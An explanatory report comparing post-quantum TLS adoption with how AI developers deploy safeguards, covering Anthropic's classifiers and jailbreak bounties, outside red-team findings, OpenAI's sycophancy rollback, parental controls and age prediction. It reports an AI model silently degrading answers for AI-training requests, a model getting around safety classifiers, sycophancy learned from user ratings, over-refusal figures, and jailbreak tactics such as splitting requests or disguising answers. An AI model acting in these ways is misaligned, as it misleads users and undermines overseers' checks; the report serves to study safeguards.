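The formula *u* ≈ *c* × *s* helps explain why published figures range from 9% to 65%. Nearly all the websites that Cloudflare serves support post-quantum key exchange, so *s* is close to one and the protected share of visits depends on browsers. That share was about 2% in early 2024 and passed 50% of human traffic in October 2025. By April 2026, it was over 65%, according to heise's *Cloudflare aims for full quantum security by 2029*.

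When Cloudflare doesn't have a stored copy of a page, it must fetch the page from the customer's own machine, the origin server. Cloudflare is the client on this connection and supports the new method, so *c* is close to one and protection depends on whether the origin supports it too. In 2023, only 0.5% of origins did. Ahmad, Jamal and Krivit report in *Automatic Key Exchange*, on Cloudflare's blog, that the share hardly changed in 2024, reached 3.7% in October 2025 and had risen to 12.8% by September 2026. A visitor's data can therefore have post-quantum protection on the way to Cloudflare but not from there to the origin.

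*Mind the Gap* (Wickramasinghe, Li and colleagues, 2026) tracked 684,494 popular domains that supported TLS 1.3. The share that chose post-quantum key exchange by default rose from 31.26% in July 2025 to 47.37% that November, but had reached only 49.22% by March 2026. Cloudflare and Fastly, which also delivers websites for its customers, accounted for nearly 70% of the protected domains. *Measurement Study of Post-Quantum Readiness of Internet* (2026) found almost the same overall share, 49.3%.

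Mail servers support post-quantum key exchange much less often than websites do. *Measuring Post-Quantum TLS Deployment Across UK Internet Sectors* (2026) examined 4,665 British organisations and found support on 44.0% of their web services but 6.4% of their mail services. *Empirical Assessment of Post-Quantum Cryptography Adoption Status in TLS* (2026) counted internet addresses instead of domains and found support on 9.11% of those that offered HTTPS. The two web figures may differ partly because a large provider can serve thousands of domains from a few addresses.

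| What the figure counts | Protected or supporting share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Human traffic to Cloudflare | Over 65% | heise |
| Popular domains whose provider manages encryption | Over 75% | Wickramasinghe and colleagues |
| Popular domains whose owner manages encryption | Under 10% | Wickramasinghe and colleagues |
| Origin servers of Cloudflare's customers | 12.8% | Ahmad and colleagues |
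| Internet addresses that offer HTTPS | 9.11% | *Empirical Assessment of Post-Quantum Cryptography Adoption Status in TLS* |

### Providers, libraries and government deadlines

The gap of more than 65 percentage points between provider-managed and owner-managed domains is strong evidence that providers drove adoption. Wickramasinghe and colleagues had to infer who managed each domain, so some classifications will be wrong, but these errors are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

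The study also tested whether government deadlines made a difference. Countries aiming to complete the change by 2030 or 2031 had lower average adoption than those with later targets (32.4% against 45.7%). But the two groups were close among domains on Cloudflare (93.5% and 94.1%) and among owner-managed domains (9.6% and 8.4%). The overall difference came mainly from how many sites in each country used a large provider.

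Site owners who run their own servers depend more on software libraries. The Go programming language enabled post-quantum key exchange by default in August 2024, and OpenSSL followed in April 2025. Support among origin servers behind Cloudflare began to rise noticeably in 2025, which fits that timing. Owners can get the protection through an ordinary update, but older settings that list permitted key exchange methods may override the new default.

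Cloudflare has also found a way to use post-quantum support that origin owners may not know they have. It used to send origins an X25519 key first and let them ask for a post-quantum one, which added a round trip. Sending the larger post-quantum key first would have avoided this, but about 0.34% of origins in an earlier study could not complete the handshake. Cloudflare now tests each origin daily, outside normal traffic, to learn which key exchange methods work. It tries the best one on a small share of that origin's connections and reverts if too many need a retry. As Cloudflare extended the system, post-quantum connections to the origins it had scanned grew from about 25 billion to 45 billion a day.

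Like Google's system for QUIC, this one uses gradual rollout, monitoring and rapid reversal, but Cloudflare does not own the servers at the other end. It does not need to, because a client can detect on its own whether a handshake succeeded.

### The lag compared with TLS 1.3

Cloudflare enabled both mechanisms on its servers before browsers used them by default, so its launch dates offer a common starting point.

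| Milestone | TLS 1.3 | Post-quantum key exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare enables it for websites | September 2016 | October 2022 |
| Chrome makes it the default | After 18 months | After 17 months, on desktop only |
| Nearly a third of a million popular domains support it | After 38 months | After 37 months |
| Half of measured connections use it | After 49 months, in desktop Firefox | After 36 months, in human traffic to Cloudflare |

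The third row compares the 31% that Holz and colleagues found in November 2019 with the 324,276 domains, or 32% of the original million, that Wickramasinghe and colleagues found in November 2025. The lists of domains differ, but the pace was very similar. The last row overstates the improvement, because Firefox also connects to many sites that lack TLS 1.3, while nearly every site on Cloudflare supports post-quantum key exchange.

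TLS 1.3 made connections faster and post-quantum key exchange makes them slightly slower, so it is surprising that the two spread at a similar pace. In both cases, a few providers made the decision for many websites, so it mattered less whether each website's owner had a reason to adopt the change.

Owning both ends looks like less of an advantage for post-quantum key exchange than it was for TLS 1.3. Facebook was far ahead of Cloudflare in early use of TLS 1.3, but no comparable gap is visible here between Google and Cloudflare, since both had prepared their servers before Chrome enabled post-quantum key exchange by default. Meta protected its internal traffic early, but that is little evidence of how soon its users benefited. Owners who manage their own servers were the slowest, and most still lacked support in 2026.

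### Certificates are harder to replace

Post-quantum key exchange protects recorded traffic, but an attacker with a quantum computer could still forge certificates and impersonate websites. This threat is less urgent, because the attacker needs the computer at the time of the connection, but it is also harder to fix. Google estimated that simply replacing today's signatures with standard post-quantum ones would add about 14 kilobytes to each handshake, more than ten times what Kyber added to the client's message.

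Certificate authorities and browser makers would also have to accept the new signatures, and websites would have to keep an old certificate for visitors with older software. Cloudflare points out that a company that controls both ends can avoid keeping two certificates. Wickramasinghe and colleagues found no post-quantum signatures on any of the domains they tracked through March 2026.

Cloudflare introduced post-quantum certificates for connections to origin servers in 2026 and plans to extend them to visitors' connections in mid-2027. On an origin connection, Cloudflare can stop accepting the old type of certificate with only the customer's agreement.

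## Anthropic's input and output classifiers, and how a filter differs from a protocol

An AI developer can put a filter on its own servers without waiting for anyone at the other end of the connection. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published test results for several generations of such filters since January 2025. Its papers and announcements include dates, error rates and costs, so readers can compare the filter rollouts with the web rollouts stage by stage.

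### How the classifiers work

Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but people keep finding techniques, called jailbreaks, for getting answers anyway. A universal jailbreak works on most questions in a field such as chemical weapons, so someone without expertise could use it at every step of a long project.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe a defence that adds two classifiers to the main model. It works roughly as follows:

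1. The developers write a list of allowed and forbidden content in ordinary language, which Anthropic calls a constitution. For chemical weapons, the list allows explanations of high-school chemistry and forbids help with acquiring restricted chemicals.
2. A language model without safety training writes example questions and answers for each category. Software then translates and rephrases the examples and applies known jailbreak techniques to them.
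3. The developers train one classifier to score prompts and another to score answers. They add ordinary harmless questions to the training data to reduce false alarms.
4. They choose a threshold for each classifier.
5. When someone uses the model, the system blocks any prompt that scores above the threshold. It also stops an answer partway through if the answer's score rises too high.

The output classifier works on tokens, the words or pieces of words that a model produces one at a time. After token *t*, it estimates *p*ₜ, the probability that the finished answer will be harmful. If the threshold is *τ*, the system stops the answer at the first token where

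*p*ₜ > *τ*

The classifier scores the answer at every token, and a single score above the threshold ends it, so a harmless answer of 500 tokens could set off a false alarm at any of 500 points. A lower threshold stops more harmful answers but also cuts off more harmless ones. Anthropic tried many combinations of thresholds and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks while keeping false refusals within fixed limits.

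### From the prototype to Claude Opus 4

Anthropic first tested a prototype against human attackers. It invited 405 people to a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for finding faults, and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on ten forbidden questions. About 183 people actively took part and spent more than 3,000 hours on it, by Anthropic's estimate. None of their 113 reports described a jailbreak that got the model to answer all ten questions with even half the detail of an unprotected model. But the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site, which was too much for a usable product.

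Sharma and colleagues then built a cheaper version from smaller models, with a longer list of allowed content. This version covered only chemical weapons. In automated tests, jailbreaks succeeded 86% of the time without the classifiers and less than 5% with them. In a sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. The classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

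These results come from different versions of the system, so combining them would overstate what Anthropic had. Human attackers faced the prototype, which refused almost half of all traffic, while the more practical version faced only automated attacks. Covering more topics also increased wrongful refusals. When the researchers applied the improved method to the prototype's wider list, which included biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, it wrongly refused about 1.74% of traffic.

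In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a model protected by the classifiers. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* mentions a bug bounty on the first-generation classifiers that found one universal jailbreak. The earlier, private bounty had found none, so the bounty it mentions was presumably the February test.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with classifiers of this kind in May 2025, four months after the paper, and nobody outside the company had to install anything. The main obstacles were in the second stage, building and testing. According to *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), the extra computing and false refusals had made the first system less practical to deploy.

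### The cheaper version of 2026

The first system was vulnerable because one classifier saw only the prompt and the other saw only the answer. Some attackers split a request into harmless-looking pieces, and others got the model to disguise its answer so that it looked harmless without the prompt. These tricks also made the model less capable. Claude Opus 4's score on a test of graduate-level science questions fell from 74.2% to 49% with one technique and to 32.3% with another. But the difference between the two suggests that attackers could find techniques that reduce capability less.

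Cunningham and colleagues first replaced the input classifier with an "exchange classifier", which scores the answer together with the prompt. In their tests it worked without a separate output classifier, but it used 50% more compute than the older pair of classifiers. They then put a small classifier in front of a larger one, so the larger one examined only about 10% of traffic.

The last change saved the most. While a model produces text, it computes large sets of internal numbers called activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a score for harmfulness. The model has already computed the activations, so the probe costs almost nothing. Averaging its score over 16 tokens during training prevents one odd token from causing a false alarm. In the final system, the probe screens everything and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger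 classifier. The score for those exchanges is

0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems. A serious bypass here is one that got a system to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

| System | Computing cost (first row = 100) | Serious bypasses found | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
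| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a large one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a large classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final system is clearly much cheaper to run, and Anthropic estimates that it would add about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4. The security gain is less certain, because testers found so few bypasses. At the third system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have turned up about 1.7 serious bypasses, so finding one doesn't show that the fourth system is harder to break. Experts working outside the bounty also found universal jailbreaks for the third system, although they needed considerable effort and automated tools.

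Anthropic reports an 87% drop in the refusal rate, from 0.38% to 0.05%. The 0.38% comes from the 2025 paper. The 0.05% comes from a month in which the final system scored live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without blocking anything. The drop is about a third when the final system is compared with the older design in the same study, and the two intermediate systems refused slightly less than the final one.

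Only a company that runs the model has the activations the probe reads, so another company that builds a product on Claude could add its own classifier but not this probe. Anthropic can apply the probe to any request its servers handle, whoever made the app that sent it.

### One model with two sets of safeguards

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two models, released on 9 November 2026, share the same underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use Mythos. The difference between them must therefore lie outside the model's weights, in layers that Anthropic can add, remove or adjust without retraining.

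The first pair, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, came out on 9 June 2026. When one of Fable's classifiers detects a request in a restricted area, the system tells the user and sends the request to a weaker model. At launch, Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions and that Fable performed about as well as Mythos in the rest.

The extra layer still worsens results for people with harmless requests. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the software developer paddo (2026) points out that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points below Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line tasks. The two models have identical weights, and the cyber safeguards caused the gap even though the tasks had nothing to do with cyberattacks. The safeguards also had a benefit, because according to paddo the weaker fallback model answered every attack that succeeded in Anthropic's own tests.

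Anthropic deliberately launched Fable with overly broad filters that blocked almost all biology questions. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* illustrates their strictness with the question "What is protein?" In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explained that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months. By then, Anthropic had spent several weeks rewriting the constitution to allow more harmless uses, consulting experts, and retraining and testing the classifier. This reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85%, but Fable still wasn't usable for professional biology research.

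Anthropic began with too much protection instead of too little because it thought that helping someone develop a biological weapon would be far worse than refusing a student's question. Google had done the reverse with HSTS, beginning with a one-day policy because a mistake could lock visitors out.

The filters continued to narrow. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests. Anthropic says Fable 5.2's safeguards are as strong as the previous model's.

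### Updating a filter after one report

Three days after the June launch, the US government put export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that barred foreign nationals from using them. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to make Fable identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code that showed how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

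By 30 June, 18 days after the order, Anthropic had trained a new classifier and the government had lifted the controls. Fable returned the next day. The new classifier blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*).

For comparison, Cisco took eight months to release a fix for firewalls that interfered with one of TLS 1.3's protections. Anthropic's filter worked on servers it ran, so it could replace the filter for all its users at once. But Anthropic still needed some outside coordination, the third stage. No one else had to change their software, but Anthropic needed the government's permission to bring the model back to all its users.

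The training method helps developers turn a few examples of an attack into many. Sharma and colleagues gave a language model descriptions of known jailbreaks, had it generate new variations, and trained the classifiers on them. Their main automated test checked whether the classifiers could handle unfamiliar attacks, using 5,681 jailbreak attempts built with techniques they had held out when varying the training examples. The protected model refused more than 95% of these attempts. People who study a particular filter and try to defeat it may still do better than a prepared set of attacks.

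Sources disagree about how serious the June bypass was. *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026), a post on the security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, says simply that attackers got past Fable's restriction within days. Anthropic calls the behaviour in the Amazon report a borderline case. In Anthropic's tests, several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and all the models it tried could write the same demonstration.

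Both accounts can be correct, because Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. A jailbreak that gets only these requests through bypasses the filter without giving the attacker anything dangerous. Anthropic has an obvious interest in describing bypasses this way, but outsiders can check its claim about other models.

### What outside testers have found

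The UK government's AI Security Institute published its *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025. The report found that, for certain kinds of harmful request, experts needed 40 times as much effort to jailbreak one model as to jailbreak another released six months earlier. The government's summary, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, describes this as an increase from minutes to several hours. Every system the institute tested remained vulnerable to some form of bypass.

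Protection also varies by company and topic. In *State of Jailbreaks*, the head of the institute's red team said that some providers' latest models might take about 30 minutes to jailbreak and others about five hours. Companies had focused on a subset of dangerous requests, so a model that resists questions about weapons may still be easy to jailbreak on other topics.

The results from 2026 are mixed. In February, the AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. In May, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that the institute's red team had recently broken through the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours and gotten it to give hacking tips. When Fable 5 came out in June, a bug bounty of more than 1,000 hours had found no universal jailbreak, but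 the institute had made progress towards one in a brief first round of testing.

Several hours of expert work is not much for a criminal group or a hostile government. The delay is more useful if the developer can notice the attack while it's happening. Anthropic's stated goal is to make jailbreaks require enough time and resources that it can detect and stop them before anyone uses them at scale. With Fable 5, it began keeping all traffic for 30 days, including that of business customers, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests.

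The research group FAR.AI measured how much it would cost an attacker to jailbreak four models reliably. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks, while xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300. All four developers run their own models and offer them in their own chatbots, so control of both ends can't explain the difference. FAR.AI had previously tested some versions of Anthropic's classifiers, but it tested all four models under the same conditions.

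### Why a filter is not a protocol

A filter needs no matching code in the user's browser, so it can score prompts from any browser or app, including old ones and apps the developer doesn't own. Cloudflare waited more than a year for browsers to start using its TLS 1.3 servers, but a filter works from the day the developer turns it on, even if the developer runs only the model.

Filters and protocols also fail differently. A TLS handshake either meets the standard or fails, and the client can tell which happened. A filter can block harmless requests or miss harmful ones, and only the first mistake is easy to see. Users complain about false refusals, and the developer can count fallbacks, but a harmful request that the filter misses passes through like any harmless one. Gradual rollouts and quick reversals therefore work well against a filter that blocks too much, but they may not reveal one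 that blocks too little.

A filter also lacks a fixed definition of success. Anthropic trains Fable's cyber classifiers to distinguish four categories of request:

- prohibited uses, such as creating ransomware;
- high-risk uses that attackers and professional testers share, such as developing exploits;
- lower-risk uses, such as finding vulnerabilities that other tools can already find;
- harmless uses, such as debugging.

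A request can move from one category to another as other tools improve. Anthropic's draft scale for grading jailbreaks gives the example of Log4Shell, a serious vulnerability in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover it then would have been serious, but the same output would not count on the scale today because every scanner detects the flaw. Whether a TLS 1.3 handshake is correct, by contrast, doesn't depend on how good other tools are.

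Each new model also brings new work. A website can change all its pages without touching its TLS software, but a probe depends on the activations of one model. More capable models can make old limits inadequate. Anthropic had long blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, and decided before launching Fable 5 that this might no longer be enough. In the month before the launch, it doubled the staff working on its cyber safeguards by moving people from other teams.

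People trying to get past a filter adapt to it, and sometimes the model itself works around the safeguards. Anthropic reports in the system card for its September 2026 models that, in rare cases, Mythos 5.1 got around safety classifiers during internal use.

Nobody can measure filters by scanning the internet, the way Holz and colleagues measured TLS 1.3. To learn how well a filter works, an outsider has to attack it, and the result depends on the attacker's skill, the questions chosen and the time available. FAR.AI's comparison covered four models.

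### Coverage times detection

The two-sided adoption formula multiplied the shares of clients and servers that support a protocol. For filters, the counterpart is

harmful requests stopped = share of traffic covered × detection rate

Suppose a developer's filter covers 90% of its traffic and detects 95% of the harmful requests it checks. The filter then stops 85.5% of all harmful requests (0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855). The developer can raise both percentages on its own if all the traffic goes through its servers.

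The formula holds only if harmful requests are spread evenly over covered and uncovered traffic, and attackers have a reason to look for the uncovered part. If half of the harmful requests in this example came through the 10% of traffic without a filter, the filter would stop only 47.5% of them. With TLS, by contrast, uneven pairing raised the protected share for Facebook's apps.

A detection rate per request can also make a filter look better or worse than it is. If attackers could make 20 independent attempts at a 95% detection rate, they would have a 64% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64). But a dangerous project may require many answers. If an attacker has a 60% chance of getting each detailed answer, which is about the success rate of the best attacker against the 2025 prototype, the chance of getting ten in a row is 0.6%. Both calculations assume that attempts are independent.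 Real attempts aren't, and a universal jailbreak is dangerous because one technique works at every step.

False refusals need a separate calculation because most chatbot requests are harmless. Suppose that 100 out of a million requests are harmful, and that the filter covers all of them and detects 95%. The table compares two possible rates of false refusal.

| Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests stopped | Harmless requests refused, in number | Share of refusals that are correct |
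|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38% | 95 | About 3,800 | 2.4% |
| 0.05% | 95 | About 500 | 16% |

Even the better filter would refuse about five harmless requests for every harmful one. If instead one request in a hundred were harmful, the worse filter's refusals would be correct about 72% of the time. So if developers don't know how common harmful requests are, they can't tell from the number of refusals how well their filter is working.

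The overall rate also doesn't show which users are affected most. Sharma and colleagues found that false refusals rose more noticeably for questions about chemistry than for traffic in general. When Chrome rejected a website's unlogged certificate, the owner could get a compliant one. But a biologist whose legitimate request Fable sends to a weaker model can't fix the classifier, and may have to apply for access to Mythos.

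### TLS also had attackers and faulty software

This contrast may make TLS sound tidier than it was. Attackers learned to force browsers down to SSL 3.0, firewalls broke correct connections, and researchers completely broke one of the post-quantum key exchange methods that Cloudflare had tested. Filters also have ordinary software bugs. One attacker of Anthropic's 2025 prototype seemed to have found a universal jailbreak, but had benefited from a bug that let the system send up to 128 more tokens after the classifier flagged an answer.

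Neither protocols nor filters are ever finished, and both need people who can repair them quickly, but a repair usually achieves more in a protocol. When Firefox and Chrome stopped retrying failed connections with older versions, attackers could no longer use those retries to force either browser down to SSL 3.0. Anthropic's new classifier in June 2026 blocked almost all attempts that used one technique, but attackers could still look for others. Repeated guessing also has almost no chance of breaking sound encryption, whereas it can get past a filter that misses a few requests in a hundred.

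This makes control of the servers more valuable after launch. Anthropic changed how Fable filters requests at least four times between June and November 2026. One of those changes took only days. After a backlash, Anthropic stopped Fable from silently giving worse answers to people who wanted help training advanced AI models, and began openly sending those requests to a weaker model instead. Most popular websites, by contrast, were still using the version of TLS that the IETF finished in 2018.

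## Safeguard changes in ChatGPT, Meta AI and Grok

Within three weeks of the US government's order in June 2026, Anthropic had trained a new classifier and deployed it to every Fable user. Three other developers could also change their products freely. OpenAI makes the GPT models and ChatGPT. Meta makes the Meta AI assistant and the apps people use it in. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, makes the chatbot Grok and bought the social network X in March 2025.

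In 2025 and 2026, OpenAI, Meta and xAI made four prominent changes to their safeguards. OpenAI withdrew a version of ChatGPT's model that flattered people too much, and later built protections for teenagers. Meta restricted what its chatbots could discuss with teenagers, and xAI restricted Grok's sexualized edits of real people's photos. The first response to each problem took between three days and five weeks, and some later measures took most of a year. Each company owned both the model and the product, so ownership can't explain these differences in speed.

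The four cases are not a representative sample, because each became well known when something went wrong in public, and in each the company eventually acted. They leave out safeguards that companies quietly added before anyone was hurt, and warnings that companies ignored without consequence. The cases can suggest what delayed these three companies, but not how quickly AI developers usually add safeguards.

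### Withdrawing the GPT-4o update

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to please its user at the expense of honesty or good advice. In April 2025, an update made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The episode lasted less than a week:

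- **Thursday 24 April:** OpenAI began rolling out the update, and finished the next day.
- **Sunday 27 April:** After two days of monitoring, OpenAI concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the written instructions that the model receives before each conversation.
- **Monday 28 April:** OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

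OpenAI could change the system prompt within hours because this required no new model. It expected the new instructions to reduce much of the harm while it prepared the full rollback, which it carried out more slowly to keep the service stable. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and none of them had to install anything.

### Why OpenAI's tests missed the problem

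OpenAI trains its updates partly through reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people also tend to favour answers that agree with them. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes more generally how a model can learn to exploit the quirks of the people who rate it instead of giving better answers. OpenAI believes the new signal and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

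Before launch, OpenAI's automated tests of the update's behaviour generally looked good. Users also seemed to like the update in an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small group and compares their reactions with everyone else's. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. None of OpenAI's launch tests measured sycophancy, although the company's published rules for its models discouraged it. OpenAI launched the update because users had reacted well, and later called this "the wrong call".

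Google also used live traffic for its QUIC experiments, which worked well because they measured what Google wanted to improve, how long people waited. Owning the product gave OpenAI plenty of data about its users' reactions, and its A/B test measured whether they liked the answers. A sycophantic model does well on that measure, so the test could not reveal the fault and may even have rewarded it.

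After the rollback, OpenAI said it would treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a launch, even when it could not measure them precisely. It also planned to test for sycophancy before each launch and to let volunteers try some updates early.

OpenAI's first explanation said mainly that the company had relied too much on short-term feedback. *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem* called it "paper thin". The software developer Simon Willison had also found it thin, but he welcomed the second, more detailed explanation and compared it to a good report on a service outage (Willison, 2025).

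### What a rollback can restore

OpenAI could restore the old version quickly because it had been in use until a few days earlier. The company already knew how it behaved at full scale and had no new behaviour to test. Google had likewise turned QUIC off at once when it found a security bug, although getting a corrected client to users took much longer.

A rollback also brings back the old version's faults. *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem* cites accounts of people whose delusions ChatGPT had reinforced, and argues that the April update worsened an existing pattern. Restoring the earlier GPT-4o could end the sudden increase but not the older pattern.

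OpenAI took longer to improve on the old version, making GPT-5 the default model in August 2025, more than three months after the rollback. The company reported that GPT-5 was less sycophantic than GPT-4o and, by its own measurement, gave over 25% fewer poor responses in mental health emergencies, which means that many of the poor responses remained.

### Parental controls after the Raine lawsuit

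In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who had died by suicide in April, sued OpenAI. They said that ChatGPT had given him information about suicide methods and discouraged him from seeking his family's help. Ars Technica's *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is “helping people”* reports the lawsuit's claim that OpenAI's system had flagged 377 messages. If that is correct, OpenAI had a classifier that could detect the danger but no way for it to alert a person who could help.

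On 26 August, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. ChatGPT might suggest a hotline when someone first mentioned suicide, but give an answer that broke its rules many messages later. OpenAI also said its classifiers sometimes underestimated how serious a message was. It promised parental controls "soon".

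A week later, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) set a one-month deadline and said that work on tools for families had begun earlier that year. OpenAI met it, launching the controls for all users on 29 September, 34 days after its first promise. The Star's *What we know about ChatGPT's new parental controls* (2025) notes that OpenAI developed the controls with Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates media for children. OpenAI also consulted the attorneys general of California and Delaware.

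The timing suggests that the lawsuit sped up the launch, but it isn't clear by how much, since OpenAI has not said when it would have launched the controls otherwise. A month would be very short for designing, building and testing the whole system, so the earlier work probably mattered.

OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) explains how they work:

1. A parent invites a teenager to link their ChatGPT accounts, or the teenager invites the parent.
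2. Once the other person accepts, the teenager's account automatically shows less graphic, sexual and violent material. Only the parent can turn this protection off.
3. The parent can also set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, or disable features such as voice, memory and image generation.
4. If software detects that the teenager may be considering self-harm, a small team of trained people reviews the case.
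5. If the reviewers see signs of acute distress, OpenAI contacts the parent by email, text message and phone alert.

OpenAI said it would accept some false alarms because it considered silence worse. It also warned that a determined user could get around the protections.

The first step relied on users opting in, a problem that server-side filters normally avoid. OpenAI owned both the model and the product, so it could make the controls available to everyone in a day, but they covered a teenager only if the teenager and a parent both agreed to link their accounts. For example, if 30% of parents sent an invitation and 80% of their children accepted, the controls would cover 24% of families (0.30 × 0.80). A teenager can also unlink the accounts at any time, although the parent then gets a notice.

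### Predicting users' ages

OpenAI intended age prediction to protect teenagers whose parents had not linked an account. It announced the plan in *Building towards age prediction* on 16 September 2025. In *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, chief executive Sam Altman wrote that the company would treat users as under 18 if it was unsure of their age. He acknowledged that asking some adults for identification would reduce their privacy, but thought this was worthwhile.

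In December 2025, OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17 to its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave (OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025)). It began rolling out age prediction on 20 January 2026, 18 weeks after announcing it.

OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists some of the signals the system uses, including how long an account has existed, the times of day someone is active, how their use changes over time and the age they gave. A later help page, OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, adds the general topics people discuss. If the system estimates that someone may be under 18, ChatGPT limits content such as violent role play, dangerous viral challenges and advice that promotes unhealthy dieting. An adult misjudged as a minor can restore full access by sending a selfie or an identity document to Persona,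 an outside verification company.

Any system that classifies users as minors or adults has to set a cutoff, and a lower one protects more teenagers but restricts more adults. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's system had at times misclassified about 12% of minors as adults. With about 100 million underage users a week, that would be about 12 million people.

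OpenAI has not published a corresponding rate for adults. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users in January 2026, according to The Star's *OpenAI rolls out age prediction on ChatGPT* (2026). If 700 million of them were adults, misclassifying 1% of those adults would put 7 million people into the version for teenagers.

Some adults, including paying subscribers, were wrongly placed under the restrictions for teenagers. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* suggests that new accounts, late-night use and questions about subjects that interest teenagers could trigger the restrictions. Some users objected more to verifying their age than to being misclassified, and one threatened to cancel their subscription if OpenAI asked for a selfie. OpenAI's help page says that Persona, which handles the verification, deletes the images within seven days and that OpenAI never receives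 them. This may reassure some people, but they still have to show their face or an identity document to a company they did not choose.

These complaints give OpenAI a reason to be cautious about classifying adults as teenagers. It also loses some revenue when it does so, because it doesn't show ads in the teenage version. A teenager whom the system misses has less reason to complain and may not know that the protections exist, so, as with Anthropic's classifiers, the company hears more about one kind of error than the other.

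### The European delay and the plan for adult content

In January 2026, OpenAI said age prediction would reach the European Union later, "in the coming weeks", because of regional requirements. In May, OpenAI's *A European youth safety blueprint for AI chatbots* (2026) said it would arrive "soon". The feature was still unavailable there on 18 August, when Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *OpenAI* noted that the EU strictly regulates the automated profiling of minors.

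OpenAI has not explained the delay in detail, but it most likely belongs to the third stage, coordinating with outside parties. The software was already running elsewhere, and European users needed no new app. OpenAI needed a way to estimate children's ages that complied with rules meant to protect their privacy, and owning both the model and the product did not help with that.

OpenAI also had a commercial reason to want age prediction. In October 2025, Altman announced that ChatGPT would allow erotic content for adults who verified their age, and suggested this would increase growth and revenue. In December, Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications, said she expected this "adult mode" in the first quarter of 2026. To offer it responsibly, OpenAI needed to separate adults from teenagers.

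Under the old rules, a teenager whom the system mistook for an adult would miss some protections. The plan made such errors more dangerous because the teenager might also get access to erotic chats. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's own wellbeing advisers unanimously opposed adult mode in January because they feared emotional dependence and expected minors to get around the age checks. OpenAI postponed it indefinitely in early March. The company said it wanted to focus on other products, but that internal concerns and technical problems had also played a part.

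The prospect of new revenue therefore gave OpenAI a reason to build age prediction, which also protects teenagers. But it was also a reason to loosen the rules for everyone the system classified as an adult, including millions of minors it misclassified.

### ChatGPT for Teens

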